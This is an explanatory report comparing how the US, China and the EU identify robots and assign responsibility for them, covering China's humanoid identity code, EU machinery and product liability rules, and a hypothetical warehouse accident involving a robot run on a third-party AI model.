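The ban controls which new models reach the market, but it does not identify individual machines or users. An approved robot usually carries an FCC ID, a code shared by every unit of a model. If a robot knocked someone over in an American shop, investigators could use the code to find the model and the company that obtained the approval. They would need a serial number to tell the robot apart from an identical one in the shop, then the maker's sales records to find the buyer and the operator's logs to learn who or what was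 controlling it.

The disclosures for conditional approval come closer to showing who is answerable for the software, because an applicant must say who is responsible for updates. But applicants send them to the Department of War, and an injured person has no obvious way to see them. A company whose robot passes the Buy American test doesn't have to make these disclosures.

The ban may indirectly make it easier to compel someone to answer. A company that builds robots in the United States has premises, staff and money there that a court can reach, while a foreign maker may have only a distributor there. But the test doesn't cover the AI model's developer, so an American-built robot could still run on a model from a company that no American court can reach.

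## China's identity code for humanoid robots

China has begun giving each humanoid robot its own code, whereas an FCC ID is the same on every unit of a model. The scheme comes from a standards committee on humanoid robots and embodied AI that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up in December 2025, according to 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026). On 22 May 2026 the committee released a standard for managing humanoid robots from production to recycling, and an online platform to hold the records.

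Yu Xiuming, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helped to organise the drafting, explained the reasons for the code to 陈 (2026), in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了!*. Each company numbered its robots in its own way, so no single system could identify robots from different makers. Robots were also moving into public places, where a battery could overheat or an arm could hit someone, and after an accident the companies involved could blame one another.

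### The 29 characters

The code has four parts, and Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives their positions. The table decodes an invented example, CNQX07W2A605SZ260503B20004217.

| Position | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | CN | Country |
| 3–6 | QX07 | Company that made the robot |
| 7–12 | W2A605 | Model, including its technical features and when it was made |
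| 13–29 | SZ260503B20004217 | Serial number of the individual robot |

The two-character country code normally shows where the robot was produced, according to 陈. In a pilot in Hubei province, it shows the brand's nationality instead, according to humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*. A robot that a Chinese company builds abroad would therefore have a different country code under each reading, but an investigator could still identify the company from the next four characters.

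The serial number alone is as long as a whole VIN. Dong Jian, who works at Yu's institute, told 陈 that reaching agreement was harder than the technology, because the leading makers already had their own numbering systems. The committee consulted more than 50 of these makers, including Unitree, and left room in the code for their own content. In the invented example, the maker uses the serial number to record a plant in Shenzhen (SZ), a build date of 3 May 2026, production line B2 and unit 4217.

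Published descriptions of the code mention no check digit, so a clerk who mistypes a character may not notice unless the platform returns no record or the wrong robot's record. No part of the code identifies an owner or operator.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Suppose a shopping centre in Chengdu buys the robot described in the table to greet customers. Under the standard, its maker must give it a permanent code before it leaves the factory. Every humanoid sold or used in China must also have an entry in the committee's product information system. If the maker discovers a defect common to several robots, it must recall them at once and update their entries. If the defect affected only robots from line B2, the individual codes would let the maker recall just those.

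If a knee joint fails on a shopping centre's robot, the centre must use a qualified repairer, who needs authorisation from the "managing party" to replace a key part. Published accounts don't specify whether that party is the maker, the platform or someone else. After replacing the part, the repairer must bind the identity code to the robot again and retest the robot, according to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026).

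A robot may outlast most of its parts, so without rebinding, an investigator could look up the robot and find test results for a knee that a repairer had thrown away. The rule probably works well for authorised repairs, but a repairer who fits a second-hand joint without permission has no reason to report it.

The standard appears weakest when a robot changes hands. Liu Chuanhou, chief operating officer of the Hubei centre that runs the pilot, said a new user could check a robot's performance and service history through its code to avoid repeating tests. But if the shopping centre sold its robot to a school, there is no requirement in published accounts of the standard for the seller to report the sale or the school to register. China's drone rules require the old registration to be cancelled and a new one made. The robot's entry could therefore lead police to its maker but not to the school.

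Before recycling, someone must erase the robot's stored data and release all its bindings. Batteries and other hazardous parts go to licensed firms, and nobody may refurbish a scrapped robot for resale. Erasing the data protects people the robot's cameras recorded, but it could destroy evidence if an owner scrapped the robot soon after an accident. Investigators would then depend on any data the platform had kept.

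### What the platform holds

Anyone who scans a robot's code with a phone can see its manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). The platform also holds a technical file for each product with the main specifications that the makers could agree on.

Hubei's pilot would keep a broader record, including hardware specifications, the robot's "intelligence level", its maintenance history and the settings in which it has worked. Users could also use a management platform to see live data on joint wear, battery condition and how accurately the robot moves. Liu said operators could use these records to find a fault and decide who was liable.

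The Next Web says the national system already monitors robots live and that the record includes software training history, but it names no source for either claim. Liu described what the pilot's system could do, so it is safer to treat live monitoring as a plan until the committee publishes a list of the data robots must send.

The Hubei centre expects manufacturers, operators and regulators to use the records. The committee does not appear to have published rules on who may open which parts of them or how long the platform keeps them. Someone injured by a robot could learn the maker's name from a scan, but would probably have to go through the police or a court to see the maintenance history.

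### Do companies have to use it?

English-language reports from Chinese state media describe the code as compulsory. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that the standard "mandates" a code for every humanoid and enforces a rule of "no code, no market access". Beijing Daily also used "mandates".

Guangming Daily, another state newspaper, reported in June that only group standards existed so far, and that mandatory national standards and industry standards were still in preparation. Group standards come from associations and are voluntary, so the identity code standard binds only companies that have agreed to follow it. The launch reports support this reading, because they list no penalty for leaving off a code. They also don't give the standard's official number.

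Turning the document into an industry standard might not change this. A 2023 consultation draft of China's rules on such standards, *行业标准管理办法（征求意见稿）*, made them voluntary unless a higher law provided otherwise and barred them from imposing licences or registration. If the final rules kept that wording, compulsory filing would need a stronger legal basis.

The ministry proposed one on 5 November. Its draft measures would cover every kind of robot, including the fixed industrial arms that the American ban leaves out. 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) describes what a manufacturer would have to do:

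1. Apply for codes on the ministry's platform, normally for no more than three times the previous year's output.
2. Mark every robot before it leaves the factory, in a form people can read, a form machines can read and a digitally stored form.
3. File the code within 20 working days of marking the robot, and keep evidence that the details are true.
4. File the existing serial numbers of robots it sold before the measures took effect.

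Under the limit on applications, a company that made 2,000 robots last year could normally request 6,000 codes this year. The limit is presumably meant to stop companies from stockpiling codes that could end up on unrecorded robots. The platform would also cancel codes from the previous year that a company had not filed by 31 January.

Three kinds of marking would make a crude forgery easier to catch. If someone put another robot's label on a stolen one but didn't change the code in its memory, an officer could find the mismatch. If a forger changed all three markings, the stolen robot would carry another robot's genuine code, as a cloned car carries another car's plates. The account of the draft mentions no digital signature that could expose the copy.

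Under the 20-day allowance, a robot could leave the factory, reach a customer and injure someone before its maker had to file the code. Requiring makers to file it before sale would close this gap.

The draft's code differs from the one launched in May. The new code has a manufacturer code, a product description, a sequence number and a part for "other codes". It follows a new national standard, GB/T 48541-2026, which was still out for consultation in November. *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (IT之家 [IT Home], 2026) points out that "GB/T" denotes a voluntary national standard, but a regulation that cites one can make it binding in practice. It is unclear whether robots with 29-character codes would need a second code or whether makers could file the old one as a serial number.

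Public comments on the draft measures were due by 5 December. 中财网's account mentions no penalties, so even a final version might depend on other laws for enforcement. Until the ministry adopts the measures, companies use the 29-character code only by agreement. Xinhua reports that more than 30 leading makers have signed agreements, as have Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu, Ningbo and other members of a group of 20 AI cities. A city that has agreed to promote the scheme could presumably require the code on robots it buys.

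### How many robots have a code

At the launch, the platform covered more than 100 companies, about 200 models and more than 28,000 robots. Xinhua repeated these figures in June, and IT Home was still using them in November. The committee does not appear to have published a later count.

Most makers seem to be taking part, since China has roughly 140 companies trying to build humanoids, according to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*. A smaller share of the robots seems to have codes. Chinese companies shipped about 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to figures in humanoid.guide's report, and made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to the news summary site AiSeek in *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026). The 28,000 robots with codes in May would be about half of the combined total of roughly 54,000.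 The comparison is rough because production continued after the May count and the 2025 figure measures shipments, not output.

A code in the database also doesn't prove that the robot carries a readable mark. In June, Beijing Daily described the robots' "ID cards" as still to come. In Hubei, the pilot centre had completed filings and coding tests for a first group of companies, but official numbering was waiting for national standards.

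Xinhua reported that Unitree has connected all its machines to the platform, which should make a robot like the one in the Macau incident easier to identify. If that robot had carried a readable code, the police could have learned its maker, model and production date. They would still have needed the man testing it, or Unitree's sales records, to find the education centre that owned it. There appears to be no public report of investigators using a code to trace a robot after an incident.

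### Misuse or defect?

Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, argues that after an accident it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect without a live, trustworthy chain of data. If the robot in Chengdu dropped a box on a customer, the maker might blame the staff for overloading it, and the staff might reply that its elbow failed. Data on the load, the wear in the elbow and the last repair could settle the dispute.

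Xie is right that a company with a stake in the outcome usually holds this evidence. In the Cruise case, the company had to explain the crash and also held the best video of it. A platform that received data while the robot worked would at least limit what the maker could rewrite afterwards.

But the argument supports keeping good records more than it supports the code. The code links a repair record to the right robot, but it can't show how heavy the box was. The live data would come from the maker's own sensors and software, so the platform could receive and store false readings. To make the chain trustworthy, the committee would need rules on what a robot must record, how soon it must send the data and who checks it. The published accounts don't describe such rules.

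### The AI model is missing

None of the 29 characters identifies the AI model that controls the robot or that model's developer. The six characters for the product model describe the robot, including its technical features. Hubei's "intelligence level" may show how capable the software is, but different programs could have the same level. The Next Web's "software training history" would come closer to identifying the model, but it wouldn't necessarily show which version was running on the day of an accident.

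Yu listed algorithm upgrades among the situations in which responsibility is unclear. But as far as published accounts show, the rules on rebinding and retesting apply only to key physical parts. A robot needs a new test after a repairer replaces one elbow, but the rules may require nothing when the maker installs a new AI model that changes how both arms move.

The committee could treat the AI model as a key part. Each update would then add an entry with the developer's name, the version and the time of installation. Retesting every robot after every update would be impractical, but the maker could test one robot of each type and file the result for the rest. Some robots run their AI in a data centre, where the developer can change the model without touching the robot. For these, the company hosting the AI would have to provide the entry.

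### Reading the code of a moving robot

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a robot has to transmit its code while working, so someone would have to get close enough to scan the mark or read the code from the robot's memory. A witness is unlikely to read 29 characters on a walking robot. This is a smaller problem than with drones, because a robot that hurts someone is usually still there afterwards. It would still matter if the robot walked away, if its owner removed it before the police arrived, or if the only evidence was a video.

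Rules for recognising a robot's unique identifier may follow. In August the ministry announced a draft guide to humanoid standards that includes ways to do this, according to Xinhua. Guangming Daily reports that standards on electronic geofencing are also planned. Geofencing would require the robot, or a system controlling it, to determine the robot's position.

Under a separate draft ethics standard, which opened for comment in December, humanoids that work closely with people would continually identify themselves. AiSeek's summary calls these "identity reminders", so they are probably meant to tell people that they are dealing with a robot. That would help a care home resident, but it wouldn't help police tell one robot from another.

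### Privacy and ownership

The main objection to the platform is how much the state could learn from it. Six Degrees of Robotics, in an article that Biometric Update summarises, argues that companies that want legitimate market access will have to join the registry, which creates "a continuous data relationship between the state and the machine itself".

The privacy risk depends on whether Hubei's collection of live data becomes a national requirement. A register of makers, models and repairs reveals little about anyone, but data on a household robot's battery use and joint wear could show when people are at home and how much help they need. Its work settings could reveal that it assists someone with a disability.

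Some of this data is worth collecting for safety, since a maker that sees joints wearing out early in hundreds of robots can recall them before anyone is hurt. But the maker could do that with its own data and report the defect to the regulator, and police could ask for one robot's records after an accident. A central live feed would also protect against a maker altering its data, but an independent body that held the records and released them only for an investigation might do the same.

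The article also questions what it means to own a machine that the state supervises for its whole life. Most regulation of an ordinary appliance ends when someone buys it, but the owner of a coded humanoid can't freely choose who replaces a key part or refurbish the robot after scrapping it. Cars are already subject to similar rules, such as inspections and recalls. The restriction on repairs is harder to defend if the "managing party" turns out to be the maker, because the company could then refuse independent repairers on the pretext of safety.

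### Outside China

Yu wants the code to support exports through mutual recognition, in which other countries would accept Chinese codes. According to Biometric Update, foreign governments are unlikely to adopt a scheme that gives the Chinese state continuous access to robots in their territory. They could accept the code without the data feed. A police officer abroad needs only a reliable way to turn the 29 characters into a maker, model and production date, much as VINs work across borders without transmitting live data.

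Even that would leave gaps, because the standard requires a code on every robot that leaves the factory but the filing duty covers only robots sold or used in China. The platform might have no entry for a robot that was exported or never left the factory. An exported robot's foreign buyer and repairers would have no duty to update any entry.

China is also tightening control over robot exports. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need licences for certain legged and wheel-legged robots and related components, software and technology, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). Licence applications could give Chinese officials a record of where a robot was going, but nothing suggests that officials will link that record to the robot's code or share it with the receiving country. The United States has stopped approving most new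 foreign-made humanoids. If a Chinese robot injured someone in another country, its code could identify the maker, but local authorities would need their own rules to find an importer or owner they could hold accountable.

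## European product rules for robots

The European Union relies on product law rather than a register of robots like China's. Under that law, a company inside the Union should answer for each robot sold there, even if the maker is in Shenzhen or Seoul. The main law for robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Machines that lawfully reached the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

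The regulation covers factory arms, warehouse robots and humanoids that work for businesses. It excludes cars, drones where aviation law deals with the same risks, and household appliances that come under the Union's electrical or radio equipment rules. The appliance exclusion probably applies to robot vacuums, but the text is unclear on whether a humanoid that folds laundry at home is a household appliance.

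### How an imported robot reaches the market

Suppose a Dutch company imports 50 wheeled warehouse robots from a Chinese maker in March 2027. The two companies have to take these steps before the first sale:

1. The maker assesses the risks and collects its evidence that the design is safe in a technical file.
2. The maker carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the regulation's safety requirements.
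3. The maker draws up an EU declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for compliance. Unlike the American declaration for connected cars, this one is about safety, not the origin of software.
4. The maker puts the CE marking on each robot to indicate that it meets the Union's requirements.
5. The maker marks each robot with its model, its year of construction, and the maker's name and postal address.
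6. The importer checks that the maker has done all this, and adds its own name and address.

The makers of most machines do their own assessment for the CE marking, and no authority sees the technical file unless it asks. Buyers can easily mistake the marking for official approval. Some riskier machines must be assessed by a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national government has designated, and its number then appears after the CE marking.

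Anyone who can read the label has two companies to contact, one of them in the EU. The label may not identify the individual robot, because the regulation requires only a serial number "that exists" and doesn't seem to oblige makers to number their robots. Most makers presumably number them anyway, because they need the numbers for warranties and repairs.

The importer must keep the declaration for at least ten years and make sure authorities can get the technical file. If it learns that the robots don't comply, it must fix, withdraw or recall them. An importer that sells the robots under its own brand takes on all the maker's duties.

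Authorities can also follow a robot along the supply chain. For ten years, each maker, importer and distributor must be able to name its supplier and the company it supplied. A warehouse that buys robots for its own use isn't part of this chain, so the regulation doesn't require the last seller to keep the warehouse's name. Investigators would have to rely on ordinary sales records to identify the buyer.

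Companies may show a non-compliant robot with none of these labels at a trade fair or demonstration if a visible sign says that it doesn't comply and isn't yet for sale. They must protect the public during the demonstration, but a prototype humanoid that knocks over a visitor might not have an importer's name on it.

### Safety functions that learn

A safety function reduces a risk to people, for example by stopping a robot arm when a camera detects someone stepping close. Most makers can assess such functions themselves if they follow the Union's agreed standards. If the function relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the maker must use a notified body. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, this requirement applies to only six categories of machinery and components, two of which cover learning safety functions.

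The notified body assesses only the safety system. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a large AI model to decide which box to pick up, while a conventional laser scanner cuts the power when someone comes near. The model isn't performing a safety function, so the maker can assess the whole robot without a notified body. This is sensible if the scanner can prevent every serious injury, but it is less reassuring for a humanoid, which may fall on someone if its power is cut.

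The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A neural network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but a maker could argue that a network whose training ended in the factory does not. Even if that argument succeeded for a camera that detects people, the camera would be on a second list, which covers protective devices that detect people. The maker could then avoid using a notified body only by following standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

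A robot designed to evolve must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the robot nor its user may change settings during learning if the change could create a hazard.

### What the robot must record

The regulation requires several records that would help after an accident.

| Record | How long it must last |
|---|---|
| Software now installed that the robot needs to operate safely | Available at all times |
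| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety decisions of a self-evolving system | One year after collection |
| Technical file and declaration | At least ten years after sale |

These records include more about software than a VIN or China's robot code does, but they still may not identify the AI model that was steering the robot. The version log covers safety software, which may not include a model that only picks boxes. The robot must also collect evidence of any change to its installed software, so the records should at least show if somebody replaced the model.

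The five-year limit could leave gaps in the records of machines that last longer. If an integrator uploaded safety software in 2028 and nobody changed it, the record of that upload could disappear in 2033. The robot would still have to display the version it was running, but investigators might not be able to find out when the integrator had installed it.

The log and the decision data exist "exclusively" to show that the machine complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker can't use the Machinery Regulation to demand them. An authority can also demand source code or programming logic from the technical file if it needs them to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as code written in a programming language that humans can understand. That excludes the weights of an AI model, though a broader duty to hand over all information needed to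 demonstrate conformity might cover them.

### Changing a robot

Factories often modify machines after buying them, sometimes without the maker's agreement. Under the regulation, someone who makes a "substantial modification" becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine and must complete a new assessment and declaration. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

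A modification can be physical or digital, but it is substantial only if it meets all these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that mean altering the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition makes the test narrow. A new AI model could change almost everything a robot does without counting as a substantial modification, if the existing safety controls are still adequate.

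Suppose a Slovak factory buys a robot arm from a South Korean maker through an Austrian importer in 2027. The arm has no gripper or set task, so it probably counts as partly completed machinery, which can't perform a specific application until someone builds it into something else. The Korean company, as the arm's manufacturer, supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The arm doesn't get a CE marking under this regulation. The Austrian importer adds its own name and address.

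A Czech integrator then fits a gripper, a fence and safety controls so that the arm can stack boxes. The integrator has made the finished machine, so it is the manufacturer of the whole installation and must assess it, declare its conformity and apply the CE marking. If the factory's own engineers had done this work, the factory would be the manufacturer, because the definition includes companies that build machines for their own use.

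In 2029 the factory wants a new control model from another software company. The answer now depends on what the model does and who installs it.

| What happens | Manufacturer of the installation |
|---|---|
| The factory installs a model that grips more accurately at the same speed | Still the integrator |
| The factory installs a model that moves faster, and must wire an extra scanner into the safety controls | The factory |
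| The integrator installs the faster model and the scanner | The integrator, with a new assessment |
| The integrator had already planned for the faster model in its original assessment | Still the integrator |

The software company is not in the table because it supplied a model and somebody else made the change. If it installed the faster model remotely, it might be the person who made the modification. It would also be a manufacturer if it sold software designed to perform a safety function as a separate product, because the regulation treats such software as a safety component.

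Because of the first condition, a factory would like the integrator's paperwork to cover future models, so that the integrator remains responsible, while the integrator would rather it covered very few. Their contract will probably settle what the integrator planned for, and it would be worth agreeing on this before the first update.

It would also be less clear whether anyone counted as the importer if the factory had ordered the arm directly from South Korea. The regulation defines an importer as a company in the Union that places a foreign product on the market, and a factory that buys an arm for its own use isn't supplying anyone.

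### Compensation for defective products

The Machinery Regulation lets authorities act against a company, but it doesn't compensate anyone. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, so two identical robots in one warehouse could be subject to different rules. EU governments can't adopt stricter or more lenient versions of the new rules, according to Poland Insight's *EU Product Liability Rules Overhauled*.

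The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company that supplies a robot's AI model can therefore be liable even if it never handled the robot. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a robot maker that builds an exempt AI model into a robot it sells is responsible for a defect in the model.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was installed under the finished product maker's control. That control includes updates the finished product maker supplies or authorises. In the Slovak example, a worker hurt because of a defect in the arm could recover the full amount from any one of the Korean company, the Austrian importer or the Czech integrator. If the factory had installed a defective control model without the integrator's consent,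 the integrator would have a good argument that the model was outside its control.

When the maker is outside the Union, an injured person can claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative, a person or company in the Union that the maker has appointed in writing. If there is neither, they can claim against the fulfilment company that stored, packed and dispatched the product. A distributor can be liable if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month. Online marketplaces can also be liable in some circumstances. EUbusiness reported that the aim is to ensure that victims can always claim against a company in the Union.

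The directive also helps claimants get evidence, most of which companies hold. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. The same presumption applies if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation, so the presumption could apply to a robot without the log required by the Machinery Regulation.

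A court might not be able to order disclosure of the log itself, because the Machinery Regulation reserves it "exclusively" for showing compliance to authorities. A claimant would argue that the directive covers any relevant evidence the company has. The company might reply that "exclusively" rules out other uses. The Union could have avoided this dispute by allowing courts to use the log.

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal files. A factory couldn't claim the cost of a stopped production line.

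### Cybersecurity and AI

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers the security of most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Makers must design them securely and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also keep a software bill of materials covering at least the product's main components, which authorities can demand but makers don't have to publish. Under the timetable in the 2024 text, the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 makers have had 24 hours to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. The Act also covers remote computing that the product needs to work, if the maker designed it or was responsible for its design. An AI model running in the robot maker's data centre would fall under the Act as part of the robot, but a model that another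 company offers to all its customers over the internet might not.

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) would have applied directly to some robots, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, exempted machinery from most of it. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The amending law doesn't require the Commission to carry over Article 25 of the AI Act, under which a company that supplies an AI component must agree in writing what information and help it will give the maker of the high-risk system. Unless the Commission adds a similar duty, the maker of a robot running a third-party model will depend on its contract to get the developer's records after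 an accident.

### Border checks and direct sales

Regulation 2019/1020, a separate law on how authorities check products, applies to machinery, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* confirms. Customs officers can hold a robot if it lacks the CE marking, the required documents or the name of a responsible company in the Union. They must release it after four working days unless a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, asks them to keep it or needs more time.

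Market surveillance authorities can also act after a sale. If a robot is dangerous and breaks the rules, they must order the company to correct it, and if that fails they ensure it is withdrawn, recalled or banned. Other countries are told of the decision, and if neither they nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified throughout the Union. A false or missing importer's address is a breach in itself, so an authority can act on it before anyone gets hurt.

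Inspectors can check only a small part of what arrives. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion parcels worth €150 or less entering the Union in 2024, or more than 12 million a day, and about nine in ten came from China. Few of these parcels can have contained robots, because most robots cost far more than €150. The count therefore gives a sense of customs officers' workload, but not of how many non-compliant robots get past them.

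In the same year, national authorities sent a then-record 4,137 alerts through Safety Gate, the Union's warning system for dangerous consumer products. Cosmetics and toys were the largest groups. The rise could reflect more dangerous goods, more inspections or both, and the system provides little information about industrial robots.

Direct online sales are the hardest to police, since a buyer can order a robot from a foreign website with no importer involved. Regulation 2019/1020 still requires a responsible company in the Union, which can be an authorised representative, but a representative may have little more than an address and a folder of documents. The Product Liability Directive makes the representative liable, so an injured person has someone to sue, though a small firm with no insurance might be unable to pay. If the seller ignores the rules, customs officers may be the only people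 in the Union able to notice.

Fines vary by country. The Machinery Regulation requires penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no amounts, and national governments had until 20 October 2026 to tell the Commission what they had chosen. An importer might therefore bring its robots in through a country with low fines and few inspectors, although authorities in other countries could still act once the robots were on sale there.

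### Industry's objections

Manufacturers have objected most to overlapping rules. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, explains that under the original AI Act, an AI safety component in a machine could have had to meet both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. The July amendment largely accepted the objection. It also narrowed the term "safety component", so that AI intended only for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't count as performing a safety function. A component still qualifies if its failure endangers people, so the term could still cover some of the control models that companies hoped to exclude.

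KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The case for it is that robot makers should find their safety duties in one law, and that inspectors who know machines are well placed to judge compliance. The drawback is a wait until August 2028 for detailed AI requirements, although the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning systems apply from January 2027.

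The second dispute is over Omnibus IV, a package of amendments that would make electronic declarations of conformity compulsory. The Machinery Regulation lets makers provide the declaration on paper or through a link. In February, the machine-tool industry's association, CECIMO, published a joint statement, *Industry Calls for a Pragmatic Approach to Omnibus IV Digital Requirements* (2026), complaining that machinery makers would get no transition period. Other industries would get 24 months, according to eComercio Agrario's *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*. A Council of the European Union note dated 26 June, *Omnibus IV* (2026), still listed the package as a proposal.

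Makers have known since 2023 that the EU Machinery Regulation would apply from January 2027, but compulsory electronic declarations were proposed later, so the complaint about short notice is reasonable. Electronic declarations would still help with tracing. An inspector or an injured person could use a code on the robot to find its declaration, even if the importer had lost the paper copy or gone out of business, as long as the maker kept it online.

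Companies also lack agreed standards for AI in machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, describes the regulation as the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function. Until the regulation has its own standards, makers may rely on those for the AI Act, but the Union postponed that act's high-risk rules partly because its standards were late. A maker of a learning safety system will therefore have to persuade a notified body case by case, which is slow and expensive for a small company. Postponing this assessment until the standards are ready would be cheaper, but people would then work beside these robots before anyone independent had examined the part meant to protect them.

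## A robot running another company's model: whom would each scheme name?

Many robots now run on AI models from companies that didn't build them. An Apptronik humanoid using Google DeepMind's models sorted brackets on Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 per cent success rate. One of those models, Gemini Robotics 2.5, also controls the Franka Duo, a robot platform with two-finger grippers, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that that model's predecessor can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. LifeArchitect's *Humanoids Table* lists Nvidia's GR00T N1 model in humanoids from two other companies, NEURA Robotics and Wandercraft.

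General language models, built mainly for writing and coding, can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test on a simulated Unitree G1, the type of robot in the Macau incident. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and another OpenAI model in 41. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none got any laundry into a washing machine.

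Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second on an index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every model designed for robots. The language models are still slow. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the best model finishes one task in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

A robot's maker and the company that supplies its model may have no agreement with each other. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* announced that any developer could use the model of that name, which plans a robot's tasks, over the internet. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, connected GPT-6 Astra to a real two-armed robot for about $5 an attempt. The model succeeded 90 per cent of the time on a test of choosing objects, against 30 per cent for conventional control software. A warehouse could also connect a model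 to its robot without telling the robot's maker.

Customers can also download a model and run it themselves. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid Foundation Models*, a directory of 40 models, lets users filter for those with open weights. The Chinese start-up Spirit has put its robot model on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

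### An accident with five companies

Suppose a humanoid robot injures a visitor to a warehouse near Rotterdam in March 2027. Five companies have a part in its work:

- A Chinese maker built the robot and sends it software updates.
- An Irish leasing company imported the robot and owns it.
- A Dutch warehouse company leases it and directs its daily work.
- A contractor in Manila gives it remote assistance.
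- An American developer trained the AI model that chooses its movements. The model runs on the robot's own computer.

At 22:05 on Monday the maker's server installs a new version of the model. At 10:38 on Tuesday the robot stops in front of a pallet and sends a request for help, and a worker in Manila tells it to pass on the left. At 10:40 the robot turns with a crate, and its arm breaks the wrist of a visitor standing in the aisle.

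The robot is still in the aisle, but the cause is hard to find. The new version may swing the arm wider than the old one, or the worker in Manila may have sent the robot towards someone the camera didn't show. The warehouse may have let the visitor walk where only robots should go. The leasing company may have skipped a service on a worn shoulder joint, and the maker may not have tested the new version on this type of robot.

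Each company has part of the evidence. The maker can read the robot's log, the contractor has a recording of the remote session, and the warehouse has its own cameras and visitor book. The leasing company has the service history, and only the developer knows how it changed the model.

The visitor needs to find one company that can pay. If the robot was defective, European product law would probably allow a claim against the leasing company, because it imported the robot. An inspector needs to find the cause, because other makers may have installed the same faulty version of the model the same night.

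### Six questions to nine schemes

The table shows what investigators could learn from each scheme if it covered this robot, including the schemes written for drones or cars.

| Scheme | Which unit? | Owner? | Who had control? | Who put it on the market? | Software? | Whom could an authority reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Remote ID | Yes | Leasing company | A location, no name | Maker | No | Leasing company |
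| Signed drone broadcasts | Yes, with proof | Leasing company | No | No | No | Leasing company |
| China's drone rules | Yes | Leasing company | A location, no name | Maker | No | Leasing company, maker |
| Vehicle identification number | Yes | Leasing company | No | Maker | No | Leasing company, maker |
| California's notice | Yes | Leasing company | The robot's software, if an officer confirms it | Maker | Version, if the regulator asks | Maker |
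| US connected-car rule | Series only | No | No | Leasing company, as importer | Supplier, in private records | Leasing company |
| US robot import ban | Model only | No | No | Maker | Only in requests for exemption | Maker |
| China's humanoid code | Yes | No | No | Maker | No | Maker |
| EU product rules | Usually | No | No | Maker and leasing company | Safety software, perhaps not the AI model | Leasing company |

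None of the nine would give investigators the name of the warehouse or the contractor, the two companies closest to the accident. The European drone rules would do better because the broadcast number belongs to the operator, here the warehouse, but they would still not identify the contractor.

The owner and market columns lead mainly to the leasing company and the maker. Neither was directing the robot on Tuesday morning, but both have contracts with the others and could pass on a request for records. California avoids the question of who was in control by making one company answer for the whole driving system. If its rule applied to this robot, that company would be the maker, because it installed the model.

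The connected-car rule would give an official the model developer's name, but not the version running at 10:40. The European log of software versions comes closest to identifying that version, but it might omit the model that moved the arm.
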